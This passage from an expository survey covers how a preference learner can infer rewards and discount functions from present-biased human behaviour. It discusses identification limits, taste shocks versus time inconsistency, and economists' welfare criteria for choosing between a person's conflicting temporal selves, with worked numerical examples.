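| Assumes noisily optimal planning | 74.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 79.7% |
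| Learns the bias, some rewards known | 91.1% | 98.5% | 91.8% | 98.8% | 89.5% |
| Learns the bias, starting from optimal planning | 87.5% | 75.8% | 87.9% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Learns the bias, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped most when the learner knew some of the rewards and the planner was both hyperbolic and noisy. Knowing some of the rewards is a demanding requirement, because a learner rarely knows for certain what a real person wants in any task. When the researchers replaced the neural network with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning, the calculation scored 96 to 97 per cent on the hyperbolic planners without noise, better than any of the learned models. The network's planning errors had lowered accuracy more than the wrong assumption about bias did. With noise, the calculation scored only about 48 per cent.

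The last row of the table is the clearest evidence that a learner can predict actions well without inferring the right preferences. On new maps, that learner predicted 71 per cent of the naive planner's actions, compared with 59 per cent for the learner that knew some of the rewards. It was the best predictor for all the planners whose scores can be compared, yet its inferred rewards were almost useless. When a network and a set of rewards can adjust to each other, they can together produce the right actions even though the rewards mean nothing on their own.

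### Other hidden causes of behaviour

Recent work applies the same method to other biases. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tended to overlook ice on the road. Standard IRL could not reproduce their routes, even when it could adjust the noise, the discount rate and a special reward for driving on ice. Unlike in the smoker's case, these poor predictions showed that the standard model was wrong.

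Banerjee and colleagues recovered drivers' attention biases from about 12 minutes of simulated driving per driver, but they gave the learner the true rewards. Schultheis and colleagues' method for inferring a person's discount function also assumes known rewards. Such methods can measure a bias where the person's goal is obvious. A preference learner could then use the estimate where the goal is unknown, if the bias carries over.

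*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who choose badly because they are still discovering what they like. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) considers feedback used to train language models. It argues that a learner should adjust how rational it assumes people are for each response, instead of discounting every judgement made in a situation where bias is likely.

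A learner can also test for a bias by changing what the person experiences. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies confirmation bias, the tendency to dismiss evidence against what one already believes. In their model, a system makes a user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives it up, while a user with strong confirmation bias dismisses the failures and keeps choosing it.

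## When choices cannot separate impatience from taste

A learner with the right model of present bias still has to estimate how strong the bias is. In the running example, the task takes 6 units of effort on day 1, so a refusal that day shows only that β times the benefit is below 6. If the person sometimes accepts by mistake, the frequency of acceptances can reveal the product, say 5.6. But a product of 5.6 is consistent with a β of 0.7 and a benefit of 8, a β of 0.8 and a benefit of 7, or no present bias and a benefit of 5.6.

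Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Choices on day 1 can identify the product but neither of its factors. A Bayesian learner will still assign a probability to each value of β, but its prior determines how it divides the 5.6 between bias and benefit, however much day-1 data it collects.

An advance choice can show that β is below 1. If the person signs up on day 0 and refuses on day 1, the benefit is above 6 but β times the benefit is below 6. β could still be far below 1, since a β of 0.25 with a benefit of 20 fits both choices. To measure β, the learner would have to vary the effort. Someone with a β of 0.7 and a benefit of 8 will sign up on day 0 for tasks of up to 8 units, but on day 1 will carry out only those of up to 5.6. Dividing the second limit by the first gives 0.7, which is β.

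That calculation assumes signing up has no appeal of its own and that nothing else about the person changes overnight. Many records of behaviour contain no advance choices.

### Why any discount function can fit

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a general version of the problem. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person chooses repeatedly among a few options, and each choice affects the situation they face next. The learner is given these effects, exactly how often the person picks each option in each situation, and the distribution of the random influences on each choice. It fixes the utility of one option at zero as a reference point. Even then, for any β and δ, exactly one utility function reproduces the observed frequencies.

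The proof works back from the last period. Nothing follows that period, so the learner can infer each option's utility from the odds of choosing it. In the period before, an option's log odds against the reference option equal the difference in their immediate utilities plus βδ times the difference in their future values. Whatever β and δ the learner assumes, it can calculate the future part, subtract it and treat the remainder as immediate utility. It can then do the same for each earlier period.

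Suppose someone does the running task on day 1 about 40 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log odds of −0.4, and the learner knows that the benefit is 8. The log odds must equal 8βδ minus the effort. The learner infers an effort of 6 if it assumes that βδ is 0.7, 8.4 if it assumes 1, and 4.4 if it assumes 0.5, and all three answers fit the person's choices perfectly.

To narrow them down, the learner needs outside knowledge about the rewards. Economists often rely on an exclusion restriction, an assumption that two situations differ in what they offer later but not in how pleasant a choice is now. Suppose a bonus raises the benefit from 8 to 10 without changing the effort, and the person now does the task 73 per cent of the time. This raises the log odds from −0.4 to +1. Two extra units of future benefit caused the increase of 1.4, so each must count for 0.7 today, and the effort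 must be 6.

This separates impatience from the unpleasantness of the work, but it doesn't separate present bias from ordinary discounting. The same choices could come from someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1, or from someone with a δ of 0.7 and no present bias, who would never abandon a plan.

In principle, a third period can separate β from δ. A reward one period away gets a weight of βδ and a reward two periods away gets βδ², so comparing responses to the two reveals δ. Abbring and colleagues prove that, with two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a limited number of pairs of β and δ can fit the data, and sometimes only one. Some data fit no pair, which means that the learner's model or its restrictions are wrong.

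In practice, the separation is fragile. Abbring and colleagues simulated three periods of choices by a million people with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5. They recovered the correct values from exact choice probabilities, but across 100 random samples the estimates were scattered along the curve βδ = 0.4. Most terms in the equations contain β and δ only as a product, so raising one and lowering the other barely affects the fit. An exponential model fitted to such data gave a discount factor of 0.40, as if these people were extremely impatient but perfectly consistent.

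The same question arises in data on household margarine purchases. The exclusion restriction is that the price of a rival brand doesn't affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today. But rival prices help predict future prices, and buying a brand makes the household more loyal to it. So if rival prices affect whether a household buys its brand or some other spread, the household must be looking ahead. An earlier analysis of these data assumed exponential discounting and estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a benefit four weeks away would count for less than 3 per cent of its value. A β of 0.41 with a δ close to 1 would give next week the same weight but would count next month almost as heavily as next week, with very different implications for how the household should save.

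Even an exponential discount factor can be hard to identify from choices. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that a single exclusion restriction can leave several possible values. They also cite Norets and Tang's earlier result that, without an assumption about the distribution of the random influences on choice, every discount factor from 0 up to 1 may again fit.

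### What a last-minute rush reveals

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) shows that leaving a task until the last minute need not be evidence of present bias. In the paper's model, a person can do a task once before a deadline and may face a penalty for missing it. The payoff from doing the task, which may be positive or negative, is drawn independently each day from the same distribution, and the person learns it only on that day. The learner is given the exact probability that the person will do the task on each day if they haven't already done it.

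Anyone with a task due by a deadline has a reason to wait, because the task may be easier tomorrow. As the deadline approaches, fewer chances of an easy day remain, so waiting becomes less attractive. The daily probability of doing the task therefore never falls, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂. The model predicts a rush before the deadline even for people with no present bias.

Conversely, Heidhues and Strack prove that any daily completion probabilities between 0 and 1 are consistent with any β and any δ below 1, as long as the probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches. For each β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would make a sophisticated person behave in exactly this way, and another would do the same for a fully naive person. Completion dates alone therefore can't rule out any degree of present bias.

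In a simple case, a task takes either 2 or 6 units of effort each day, with equal probability, and the person must do it within two days. Someone without present bias does it on day 1 if it takes 2, because waiting would take 4 on average. Someone with a β of 0.7 discounts that 4 to 2.8, which is still more than 2, so they do the same. When two people behave differently, a different distribution of effort can make their behaviour match.

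Heidhues and Strack illustrate this with two people who each have thirty days to pay a parking fine and will lose 5 units if they miss the deadline. One has no present bias, and paying takes a median of 2.7 units of effort. The other has a β of 0.8, and paying takes a median of 1.6 units, but the effort varies more from day to day. On each of the thirty days, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point. On the last day, both chances are about 73 per cent.

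A researcher can get a definite estimate of β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs, but that assumption largely determines the estimate. In another example, a person with no present bias has five days to do a task, and the payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The researcher knows the mean and standard deviation of the payoffs, the exact completion probabilities and that δ is 1, but not the shape of the distribution.

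| Assumed distribution of payoffs | Estimated β, assuming naivety | Estimated β, assuming sophistication |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The error is hard to detect from the quality of the fit. Under the normal distribution, the squared errors in the completion probabilities come to only about 0.002. A researcher who compared the four wrong distributions and kept the best-fitting one would conclude that this time-consistent person has a β of 0.82. Longer records don't solve the problem. With 30 or 60 days of data, the estimates stayed well below 1, and in a variant with a naive person whose true β was 0.9, the estimates moved further from that value as the number of days grew.

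Programmers make a similar assumption when they choose the softmax rule for convenience. If a person's choices vary because payoffs change randomly from day to day, then a softmax choice between two options implies that the difference between their payoffs follows a logistic distribution. Heidhues and Strack show that lateness alone can't establish present bias, though they don't deny that present bias makes many people finish late.

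### Rewards that fit but give the wrong advice

A learner that knows a person's discount function may still be unable to infer their rewards. If two reward functions lead to the same policy, no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm can use that policy to tell them apart, however much data it has. Skalse and Abate show that for people who don't discount exponentially, this ambiguity can be large enough to prevent a learner from identifying the best policy.

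Their small gym example, which uses hyperbolic weights and rewards of −1, −16 and 30, shows how. We can compare a naive person who has these rewards with one who gets +1 from buying a membership, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards.

| | Rewards of −1, −16 and 30 | Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying, as judged at the start | +1 | +1 |
| Value of exercising, as judged at the gym | −1 | −1 |
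| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise, worth 13 | Buy and go home, worth 1 |

Going home is worth 0 to both people, so they face identical values at each decision. Both buy the membership and go home. If they choose with softmax noise, they also make the same mistakes equally often. A learner therefore can't distinguish the person who wants to be fit from the one who likes buying memberships, even if it is given their exact discount function and the fact that they are naive.

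Sophisticated people pose a similar problem. Someone with rewards of −1, −16 and 30 never joins the gym, because they know they would go home without exercising. If they make no random slips, their behaviour also fits rewards of −1, −1 and 0. Without discounting, joining and exercising is the best choice under the first set of rewards, but staying away is best under the second.

The ambiguity arises because a choice at the gym depends only on the sum of the reward for exercising and half the later benefit. That sum is −1 if the reward is −16 and the later benefit is 30, and also if the reward is −1 and there is no later benefit. An assistant that serves the long-run self has to count the full benefit, which gives 14 in the first case and −1 in the second.

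The same ambiguity does no harm with a time-consistent person if the learner plans with that person's discount function in the same environment. The options the person chooses most often are already the best by that standard, so any reward function that explains the choices also leads to the right policy. But a present-biased person may never carry out the plan that is best from the long-run standpoint, so the learner has to work out that plan itself, which requires knowing the separate rewards.

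Observing the person in other environments could help. Someone who values the benefit at 30 would accept a treatment that provided it without exercise, while someone who only likes buying memberships would not care. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues that combines evidence from several environments, but that work assumes exponential discounting.

In all these examples, the learner knows how the person plans. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that the problem is much worse if it doesn't. They modelled behaviour as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns rewards into actions, and showed that many such combinations always fit the same behaviour. Someone who signs up for the task and then drops it could be a present-biased planner who values the result at 8. They could also be a perfect planner who enjoys signing up for things and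 dislikes doing them, or someone who has the opposite of that perfect planner's reward function and always picks the worst option according to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that choosing the simplest explanation would not help, because some of the absurd splits are about as simple as any other. Observing more behaviour, including choices made in advance, would not help either, because a perfect planner with suitable rewards can explain any of it. The learner has to start with assumptions about people that may be very reasonable but don't come from their behaviour, for example that few people choose to do tax forms because they enjoy them.

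### When plans change because tastes change

The other assumption behind advance choices is that nothing relevant changes before the day. But people get hungry, tired or busy, and economists call the resulting changes in what they want taste shocks. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that taste shocks can explain most of the changes of plan that researchers have taken as evidence of time inconsistency.

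In a study by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), people chose a snack a week in advance, and about 50 per cent picked a healthy one. When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again, and only about 20 per cent picked a healthy snack. Far more people switched to an unhealthy snack than to a healthy one.

Strack and Taubinsky describe time-consistent people who would also choose a healthy snack in advance and then often switch to an unhealthy one. On 80 per cent of days, such a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit. On the other 20 per cent, they feel gorged and prefer the healthy one by 5 units. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be, so they choose the healthy snack, which is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. When the day comes, they switch to the unhealthy snack four times out of five, even though they have no present bias.

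To match the study's figures, suppose 38 per cent of people are in this position and the other 62 per cent already know how they will feel. In advance, all of the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack, about 50 per cent of people in total. On the day, 20 per cent choose it. Strack and Taubinsky point out that every switch in this example is towards the unhealthy snack.

Surprises need not cancel out, even if some people are hungrier than they expected and others less hungry. An advance choice depends on both how likely and how strong each possible preference is, whereas a choice on the day shows only which snack the person prefers. Rare but strong preferences can therefore produce a large, one-sided shift. This also weakens the argument that ordinary surprises could not have made the Berkeley students cut their planned work on average.

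The snack story is contrived, because it requires most people to know a week ahead whether they will feel gorged, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky prove that when the options lie on a scale and people like them less the further they are from a favourite point, changes of plan contradict time consistency only if the person's ranking of some pair of options always reverses on the day. For example, someone who plans to do half of a job this week and half the next would have to do less than half this week every time. If they kept to the plan or did more even once, their behaviour would be compatible with time consistency. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of this kind whose data meet the condition. Ruling out time inconsistency is at least as hard, so failing to find it in such data doesn't show that people are consistent.

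Richer choices don't remove the problem. In an example loosely based on the Berkeley experiment, people plan to split a job evenly between a sooner and a later date. When the sooner date arrives, they choose again and do an average of 45 per cent of the job that day, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Strack and Taubinsky calculate the β that would explain these figures under different assumptions about what people learn between the two choices.

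| What people learn before choosing again | β if unpleasantness rises with the square of the work | β if it rises with the cube |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the work will be on both dates | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard it will be on the sooner date only | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard it will be on the later date only | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| That the sooner date is hard, and the later one will be somewhat hard too | 0.56 | 0.15 |
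| That the sooner date is hard, and the later one will be even harder | 1.53 | 8.17 |

In the last two rows, good news carries over just as bad news does. Every entry fits the data exactly. If people learn only about the sooner date, they put work off when doing it on that date would be especially unpleasant. A time-consistent person would have given those occasions a lot of weight when planning and assigned less than half of the work to the sooner date, so explaining the even split people planned requires a strong present bias. If they learn only about the later date, they put work off because the later date turns out to be easy, and a weaker bias, or none, is enough to explain the plan.

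The standard method for analysing such experiments assumes, as in the first row, that the shocks at the two dates are independent and have the same distribution. That is reasonable for the task of transcribing blurry Greek letters, but less so for a student's timetable, where one busy week often leads to another. If shocks can affect the two dates differently, β could lie anywhere between the lowest and highest individual estimates. For the Berkeley students, this range is 0.66 to 1.12 even after Strack and Taubinsky drop the most extreme 20 per cent of estimates.

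Taste shocks also seem large. If stable differences in β caused people's changes of plan, each person should change plans by a similar amount each time. In a food-delivery experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, the correlation between two occasions was 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences explained 4 to 11 per cent of the variation. For the Berkeley students, Strack and Taubinsky put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. A learner should therefore not treat one broken plan as a measurement of one person's β. The average person could still have present bias, since everyone could share the same bias and differ only in their circumstances.

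### Asking for a price at both dates

The snack example works because choices don't show how strongly people prefer one snack to the other. A learner can find this out by asking people, both in advance and on the day, how much they would pay to get the snack they prefer.

Suppose that, a week ahead, someone would pay $1 to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead of the healthy one 80 per cent of the time, and $5 for the reverse 20 per cent of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. A time-consistent person would pay that average in advance, so this person, who would pay $1, is time-inconsistent.

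The same method can measure β for work. Suppose the effort in the running task is equally likely to be 4 or 8 units, and payment comes well after the work. On day 0, someone with a β of 0.7 asks for a payment worth 6, because both the effort and the payment are in the future. On day 1, they ask for 4/0.7 = 5.7 if the work is easy and 8/0.7 = 11.4 if it is hard, which averages 8.6. Dividing 6 by 8.6 gives 0.7. The shocks no longer distort the estimate, because the payments reflect their size. Strack and Taubinsky note that Augenblick and Rabin's experiment, which offered different wages for immediate and later work, has this structure.

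The method requires that the value of money doesn't change with the person's appetite or workload, and that the learner knows how that value rises with the amount. This is plausible for a few dollars that arrive later, but less so for large sums, or for someone who finds out between the two dates that they can't pay the rent. Work that is a year away could serve as the measure instead of money, because people are unlikely to learn much about next year's workload within a week.

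Prices can also help show why people delay a task that has a deadline. Heidhues and Strack suggest asking people at the end of each day what they would pay to keep the chance to do the task later. As the deadline approaches, this chance should lose value quickly if people wait because tomorrow may be easier, and more slowly if they wait because of present bias.

This takes a lot of data even under favourable assumptions. In the example with uniform payoffs, five days of exact prices and completion probabilities are compatible with any β from 0.82 to 1.28, even if the learner knows that δ is 1. Twenty days narrow β tightly around its true value of 1, but only if the learner already knows δ. The calculation also assumes that the person is sophisticated, that small amounts of money have a constant value and that every day's payoff comes from the same distribution.

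### Watching one person change plans repeatedly

Repeated changes of plan make taste shocks a less convincing explanation. If someone plans to eat fruit but eats cake on each of 30 days, the chance that they prefer fruit on any given day is probably below 10 per cent. A time-consistent person would keep planning on fruit only if their preference for it on those rare days were at least nine times as strong as their preference for cake on the other days. That is possible for someone with a medical condition that occasionally makes cake dangerous, but unlikely for most people.

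This reasoning assumes that the days are alike, that one day's mood doesn't carry over to the next, and that the person knows how often each kind of day occurs. Someone who moves house or starts a new job halfway through the month violates the first assumption. Knowing what the person planned, as well as what they did, also helps. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* finds that testing for time inconsistency is very difficult using only the choices a person carries out over time, although a general test becomes possible with several such sequences of choices.

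### Asking people what they expect to do

Asking people to predict their own behaviour can separate explanations that lead to the same choices. The time-consistent person in the snack example picks the healthy snack a week ahead but knows there is an 80 per cent chance they will want to switch. A naive present-biased person who makes the same choice expects to keep it. If the learner asks both how likely they are to switch, and both then switch, only the naive person's answer will have been badly wrong.

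A sophisticated present-biased person would predict the switch as accurately as the time-consistent one, so predictions alone don't distinguish them. They differ in whether they would want the learner to rule out switching, although requests for commitment are noisy evidence. Strack and Taubinsky find that adding such requests to data on changes of plan still doesn't identify β.

The learner also has to assume that people answer honestly and understand their future circumstances. It can pay them for accurate predictions, but this gives them a reason to make the predictions come true. People may also predict wrongly because they underestimate the work, not because they overestimate their self-control. The learner can check for this by asking how long they expect the work to take, as well as when they expect to do it.

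## Welfare criteria when a person's selves disagree

A learner that has solved the identification problem knows how each of a person's temporal selves ranks every outcome. It still needs a welfare criterion, a rule for deciding which of two outcomes is better for the person when these rankings conflict. Economists have proposed several, and they give different results even for the running task, in which a person with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 can spend 6 units of effort on day 1 to get a benefit of 8 on day 2.

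### Siding with one self

The long-run criterion uses the long-run self's value for the task, which is +2. The time-zero criterion uses the earliest self's value, which is +1.4 on day 0. Doing the task is better by both criteria. A learner could instead follow whichever self is acting. On day 1, that self values the task at −0.4 and would skip it.

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the long-run and time-zero criteria agree if nothing happens on day 0 but can conflict if something does, though economists often treat them as interchangeable. If signing up on day 0 takes 1.5 units of effort, the whole project is worth 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 to the long-run self and 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1 to the day-0 self. The gap is usually small when a plan covers many dates. *Commitment and Welfare* (Caliendo and Findley, 2014) notes that the two criteria lead to almost the same saving plan unless β is unrealistically low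 or there are only a few periods.

### Plans that every self prefers

The Pareto criterion counts one outcome as better than another only if every self prefers it. It does not rank doing the running task against skipping it, because doing it leaves the day-1 self worse off, while the day-0 self wants it done, and so does the day-2 self, who gets the benefit.

Suppose the same task comes up on day 1 and again on day 2, so the second benefit arrives on day 3. The table compares doing the task both times with not doing it at all.

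| Self | Value of doing both | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.7 × (−6 + 8 − 6 + 8) | +2.8 |
| Day 1 | −6 + 0.7 × (8 − 6 + 8) | +1.0 |
| Day 2 | 8 − 6 + 0.7 × 8 | +7.6 |
| Day 3 | 8 | +8.0 |

Every self gains from doing both tasks, so doing both is better by the Pareto criterion, although doing only one was not. The day-1 self accepts a loss on its own task so that the next day's task gets done, as in Ainslie's account of personal rules. The totals for days 2 and 3 exclude past effort and benefits, but those selves would still gain if they counted the past in full, with totals of +1.6 and +4.

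The Pareto criterion supports doing the task on both days over never doing it, but it does not rank doing it on both days against doing it on only one. The day-1 self would most like to skip the first task and have the second done, which it values at +1.4. The day-2 self would most like to enjoy the benefit of the first task and skip the second, which it values at +8.

### Why a saving plan can benefit every self

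Caliendo and Findley asked whether the time-zero criterion could be justified on Pareto grounds. In one of their models, a tree bears a piece of fruit on each date, and a person can eat it immediately or leave it to ripen until the next date. If unripe fruit is worth 6 and ripe fruit 8, waiting has the same values as doing the running task. At the start, the person wants to let every piece ripen, but if their β is below 0.75, they eat each one unripe when the time comes.

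The first self to face a choice is the only one who might prefer what actually happens to the original plan. It makes a sacrifice without having inherited anything from an earlier one. For the running task repeated on n days, the plan is worth this much to the day-1 self:

8β − 6 + 2β(n − 1).

With a single task, the actual outcome is what this self wants, so the plan can't be an improvement. Each further task adds 2β. Two tasks are enough for every self to gain if β is 0.7, but four are needed if β is 0.5 and eight if β is 0.3. Caliendo and Findley prove that some number of repetitions is enough for any positive β. In their model, the threshold doesn't depend on how much weight the selves give to the past, as long as it is less than they give to the present.

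Their explanation is that each self has less control over the outcome when there are more selves. The day-1 self disagrees with the original plan only about its own task. On every other task, it prefers the plan to what actually happens, so it has more to gain from the plan as the number of tasks grows.

Saving is more complicated because spending today leaves less for every later date. Caliendo and Findley represent it as a cake that a person with logarithmic utility eats over several days. With δ = 1, the time-zero plan is to eat equal portions, but a sophisticated present-biased person eats too much early on. For β between 0.2 and 0.8, every self prefers the equal portions once there are enough days, with the number needed ranging from four to nine depending on β and the weight on the past. In an example with seven days, a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.95, the first self would give up about 0.9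 per cent of the cake to secure the time-zero plan. The last self would give up 6.6 per cent if it discounted the past like the future, and about 34 per cent if it ignored the past.

For naive savers, the evidence comes from simulations. In an earlier draft, Caliendo and Findley simulate someone who works from age 25 to 65, lives to 80 and constantly replans with a hyperbolic discount function. At every age, the person would have preferred the original saving plan to what they actually did, whether they ignored past consumption, discounted it like future consumption or counted it in full. At 40, for example, they want to save less from then on than the plan requires, but they also wish they had saved more when they were younger. When the selves ignored past consumption, however, the plan closed as little as 6 per cent of the gap between what happened and a self's ideal.

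The simulations are weaker evidence about naivety than they seem, because they also use logarithmic utility. With that utility function, naive and sophisticated savers spend the same share of their remaining wealth at each date, so foresight doesn't change their behavior.

In the later version, Caliendo and Findley leave out naive people because it is unclear whether to judge a self's welfare by what it expects or by what happens. In the two-day example, a naive day-1 self expects to skip today's task and do tomorrow's, which it values at +1.4. It values a rule requiring both tasks at only +1.0, so it would reject the rule. But without the rule the person will do neither task, so the day-1 self would be better off accepting. A sophisticated day-1 self knows this and accepts. A learner could justify imposing the rule on a naive person on the grounds that every self gains, but the day-1 self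 would disagree.

The result also requires the selves to care about one another. If each self cared only about what happened on its own date, any change to the actual outcome would make at least one of them worse off.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a criterion based on a person's choices that does not assume each self has its own preferences. They count an outcome x as better than an outcome y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, regardless of the date or how the decision is set up. In the running example, the person would commit on day 0 to doing the task but skips it on day 1, so neither option counts as better.

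A small incentive can change this. If the task comes with a day-1 treat worth more than 0.4, doing it is better than skipping it, because the person would choose the task with the treat on either day. Skipping is better if it comes with a day-1 treat worth more than 2. With a smaller treat in either case, the criterion gives no answer.

This criterion also doesn't rank the two-day rule against doing neither task, although every self prefers the rule. Someone who decides one day at a time does neither task, even though they could do both, and the criterion counts that as a choice.

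The criterion becomes less informative as rewards move further away. Bernheim and Rangel prove that for a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person, a plan x is better than a plan y exactly when

Σ (βδ)^t u(x_t) > u(y_0) + β Σ δ^t u(y_t).

The sum on the left runs over all dates from t = 0, the one on the right starts at t = 1, and consuming nothing has a utility of 0. On the left, the factor β applies again for every day of delay, because a person can lose a large reward through a series of small decisions. Suppose someone with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 1 is due a reward of 100 on day 5. On day 4, they would exchange it for anything above 70 that day. If they foresee this on day 3, they would accept anything above 49 that day. The same reasoning carried back to day 0 gives a threshold of about 17. Since there is an arrangement in which they choose an immediate 20 over the 100, the 100 does not count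 as better.

Even with a daily β of 0.95, a reward 30 days away would get only 21 per cent of its full weight on the left side. Bernheim and Rangel expect the criterion to be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement saving.

They therefore consider using only choices that settle a whole plan at once and bind the person to it. On this evidence, doing both tasks is better than doing neither, because the person would commit to both on day 0 or day 1, and after that it is too late to choose between the two plans. The single task remains unranked. When a person can divide an ordinary budget freely between dates, the only plan that can't be improved on is the earliest self's favourite. This comes close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short.

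The earliest self's preferences prevail partly because no later self can choose between plans that differ on the first day. Suppose signing up for the task in the running example takes a moment's effort on day 0. With this step added, signing up and doing the task counts as better than not signing up and skipping it, because the person can choose between those two plans only on day 0. The day-1 self dislikes the task as much as before, but its objection no longer affects the comparison.

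### When to set aside the choice made on the day

None of this establishes that the day-1 self is making a mistake. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, argue that anyone who uses the long-run criterion should have evidence of a mistake. They call a choice a mistake only if the person would choose differently in another setting and the choice rests on a misunderstanding of the options, given the information available. A preference reversal is evidence that people choose differently on different dates, but not that they misunderstood anything on either. Someone who skips the task because they can't picture the benefit does misunderstand it in this sense, but someone who sees the benefit clearly and still skips the task doesn't.

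Bernheim and Taubinsky find the evidence convincing in the case of addiction. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict rewards, and addictive substances make it overestimate the reward when cues associated with their use are present. A learner would therefore have a reason to set aside the choices a smoker makes in front of an open packet. Bernheim and Taubinsky know of little similar evidence about present bias in general.

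The quasi-hyperbolic model can't provide that evidence, because its equations fit more than one account of what is good for a person. People may be happiest living in the moment and overthink decisions about the future, in which case the day-0 self would be the biased one. Bernheim and Taubinsky suggest that some economists may favour the long-run criterion out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their values on everyone else.

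Asking the person which self to follow does not resolve the dispute. The question has to come before the task, so relying on the answer assumes that the earlier self is right.

Counting selves doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the result depends on what is counted. Every self before day 1 wants the task done and only the day-1 self objects to the effort, which seems to favour the long-run criterion. But if people make most of their decisions in the moment, counting decisions would favour the self who acts. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may judge their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate.

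### Adding up the selves' interests

A weighted sum gives an answer even when the selves disagree. If the day-0 self has a weight of w and the day-1 self has a weight of 1 − w, the running task is worth

1.4w − 0.4(1 − w),

which is positive if w is above about 0.22. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, derive such sums by adapting the theory of choice under risk. The weights can represent a planner's beliefs about which choices reveal the person's true preferences, or a moral judgement about how much each point of view should count.

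In either case, the sum requires a common unit of utility. If the two selves' units count equally, the task's total is 1.4 − 0.4 = +1.0. If each of the day-1 self's units counts four times as much, the total is 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2. Both selves would choose the same way under either weighting, so we couldn't tell from any record of choices which unit is right. Naik and Reck compare this to the old problem of weighing one person's gain against another's loss.

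Economists often use willingness to pay as the common unit. Naik and Reck show that this works only if there is some starting situation in which a person is equally well off from each point of view and values extra money equally. Present bias makes it hard for the selves to value extra money equally. Suppose they can give up enjoyment on day 1. The day-0 self would give up 2 units to have the task done, and the day-1 self would give up 0.4 to avoid it. If they give up enjoyment on day 10 instead, the amounts are 2 and 0.57. The task is therefore worthwhile if the day-0 self has a weight of at least 17 per cent in the first case, but 22 per cent in the second.

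When there is no good basis for a single set of weights, Naik and Reck suggest choosing the option with the best worst case across all plausible weights. Which option that is also depends on the starting situation. If the two selves are equally well off when the person skips the task, doing it leaves the day-1 self 0.4 below that level, so skipping is the cautious choice. If they are equally well off when the person does the task, skipping it leaves the day-0 self 1.4 below that level, so doing it is the cautious choice.

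If all the selves, including later ones, get equal weight, the total depends on how people feel about the past, which choices can't reveal because nobody can choose what has already happened. Suppose the effort of a task counts as −6 on day 1 and its benefit as +5 on day 2. If the selves ignore the past, the task's value is −0.7 on day 0, −2.5 on day 1 and +5 on day 2. The total is +1.8, so equal weighting favours the task even though the effort outweighs the benefit.

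The total falls to −2.4 if each self gives past days the same weight of 0.7 as future days. Each of the three days then has a combined weight of 1 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 2.4, so the sum ranks outcomes exactly as the long-run self does. Naik and Reck also find, in their modified model of selves, that equal weights lead to the long-run view. Discounting the past like the future does not always give this result. In Caliendo and Findley's model of lifetime saving, the combined weight on consumption rises with age if the selves ignore the past, falls with age if they count it in full, and peaks in the middle of life if they discount it like the future.

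### Objections to favouring the earliest self

Critics often call the time-zero criterion arbitrary, since a person has many selves and there is no obvious reason to favor the first. The economist Ariel Rubinstein described this criticism in 2006, though Caliendo and Findley note that he did not agree with it.

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the first self isn't special, because every self before day 1 agrees with it. That doesn't hold for people whose discounting follows a true hyperbola, because their earlier selves can disagree with each other.

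Caliendo and Findley answer that the time-zero plan can leave every self better off than what actually happens. They also argue that the criterion respects people's choices, because all the selves would choose the plan over their actual behaviour if they could. But other plans may pass the same test. If the running task comes up on three days, skipping the first and doing the other two also leaves every self better off than doing none. Caliendo and Findley leave open how many such plans there are. Their result is therefore a good argument for changing the person's behaviour, but a weaker one for holding the person to every detail of the original plan.

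Gul and Pesendorfer object that the criterion has a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves". By day 1 the day-0 self is gone, and the person who remains wants to skip the task.

The day-2 self's approval is poor evidence that the task is worth doing. That self receives the benefit, and if it ignores past effort, it would welcome almost any sacrifice made for it, including 6 units of effort for a benefit of 5. This weakens the argument that the planner also protects future selves.

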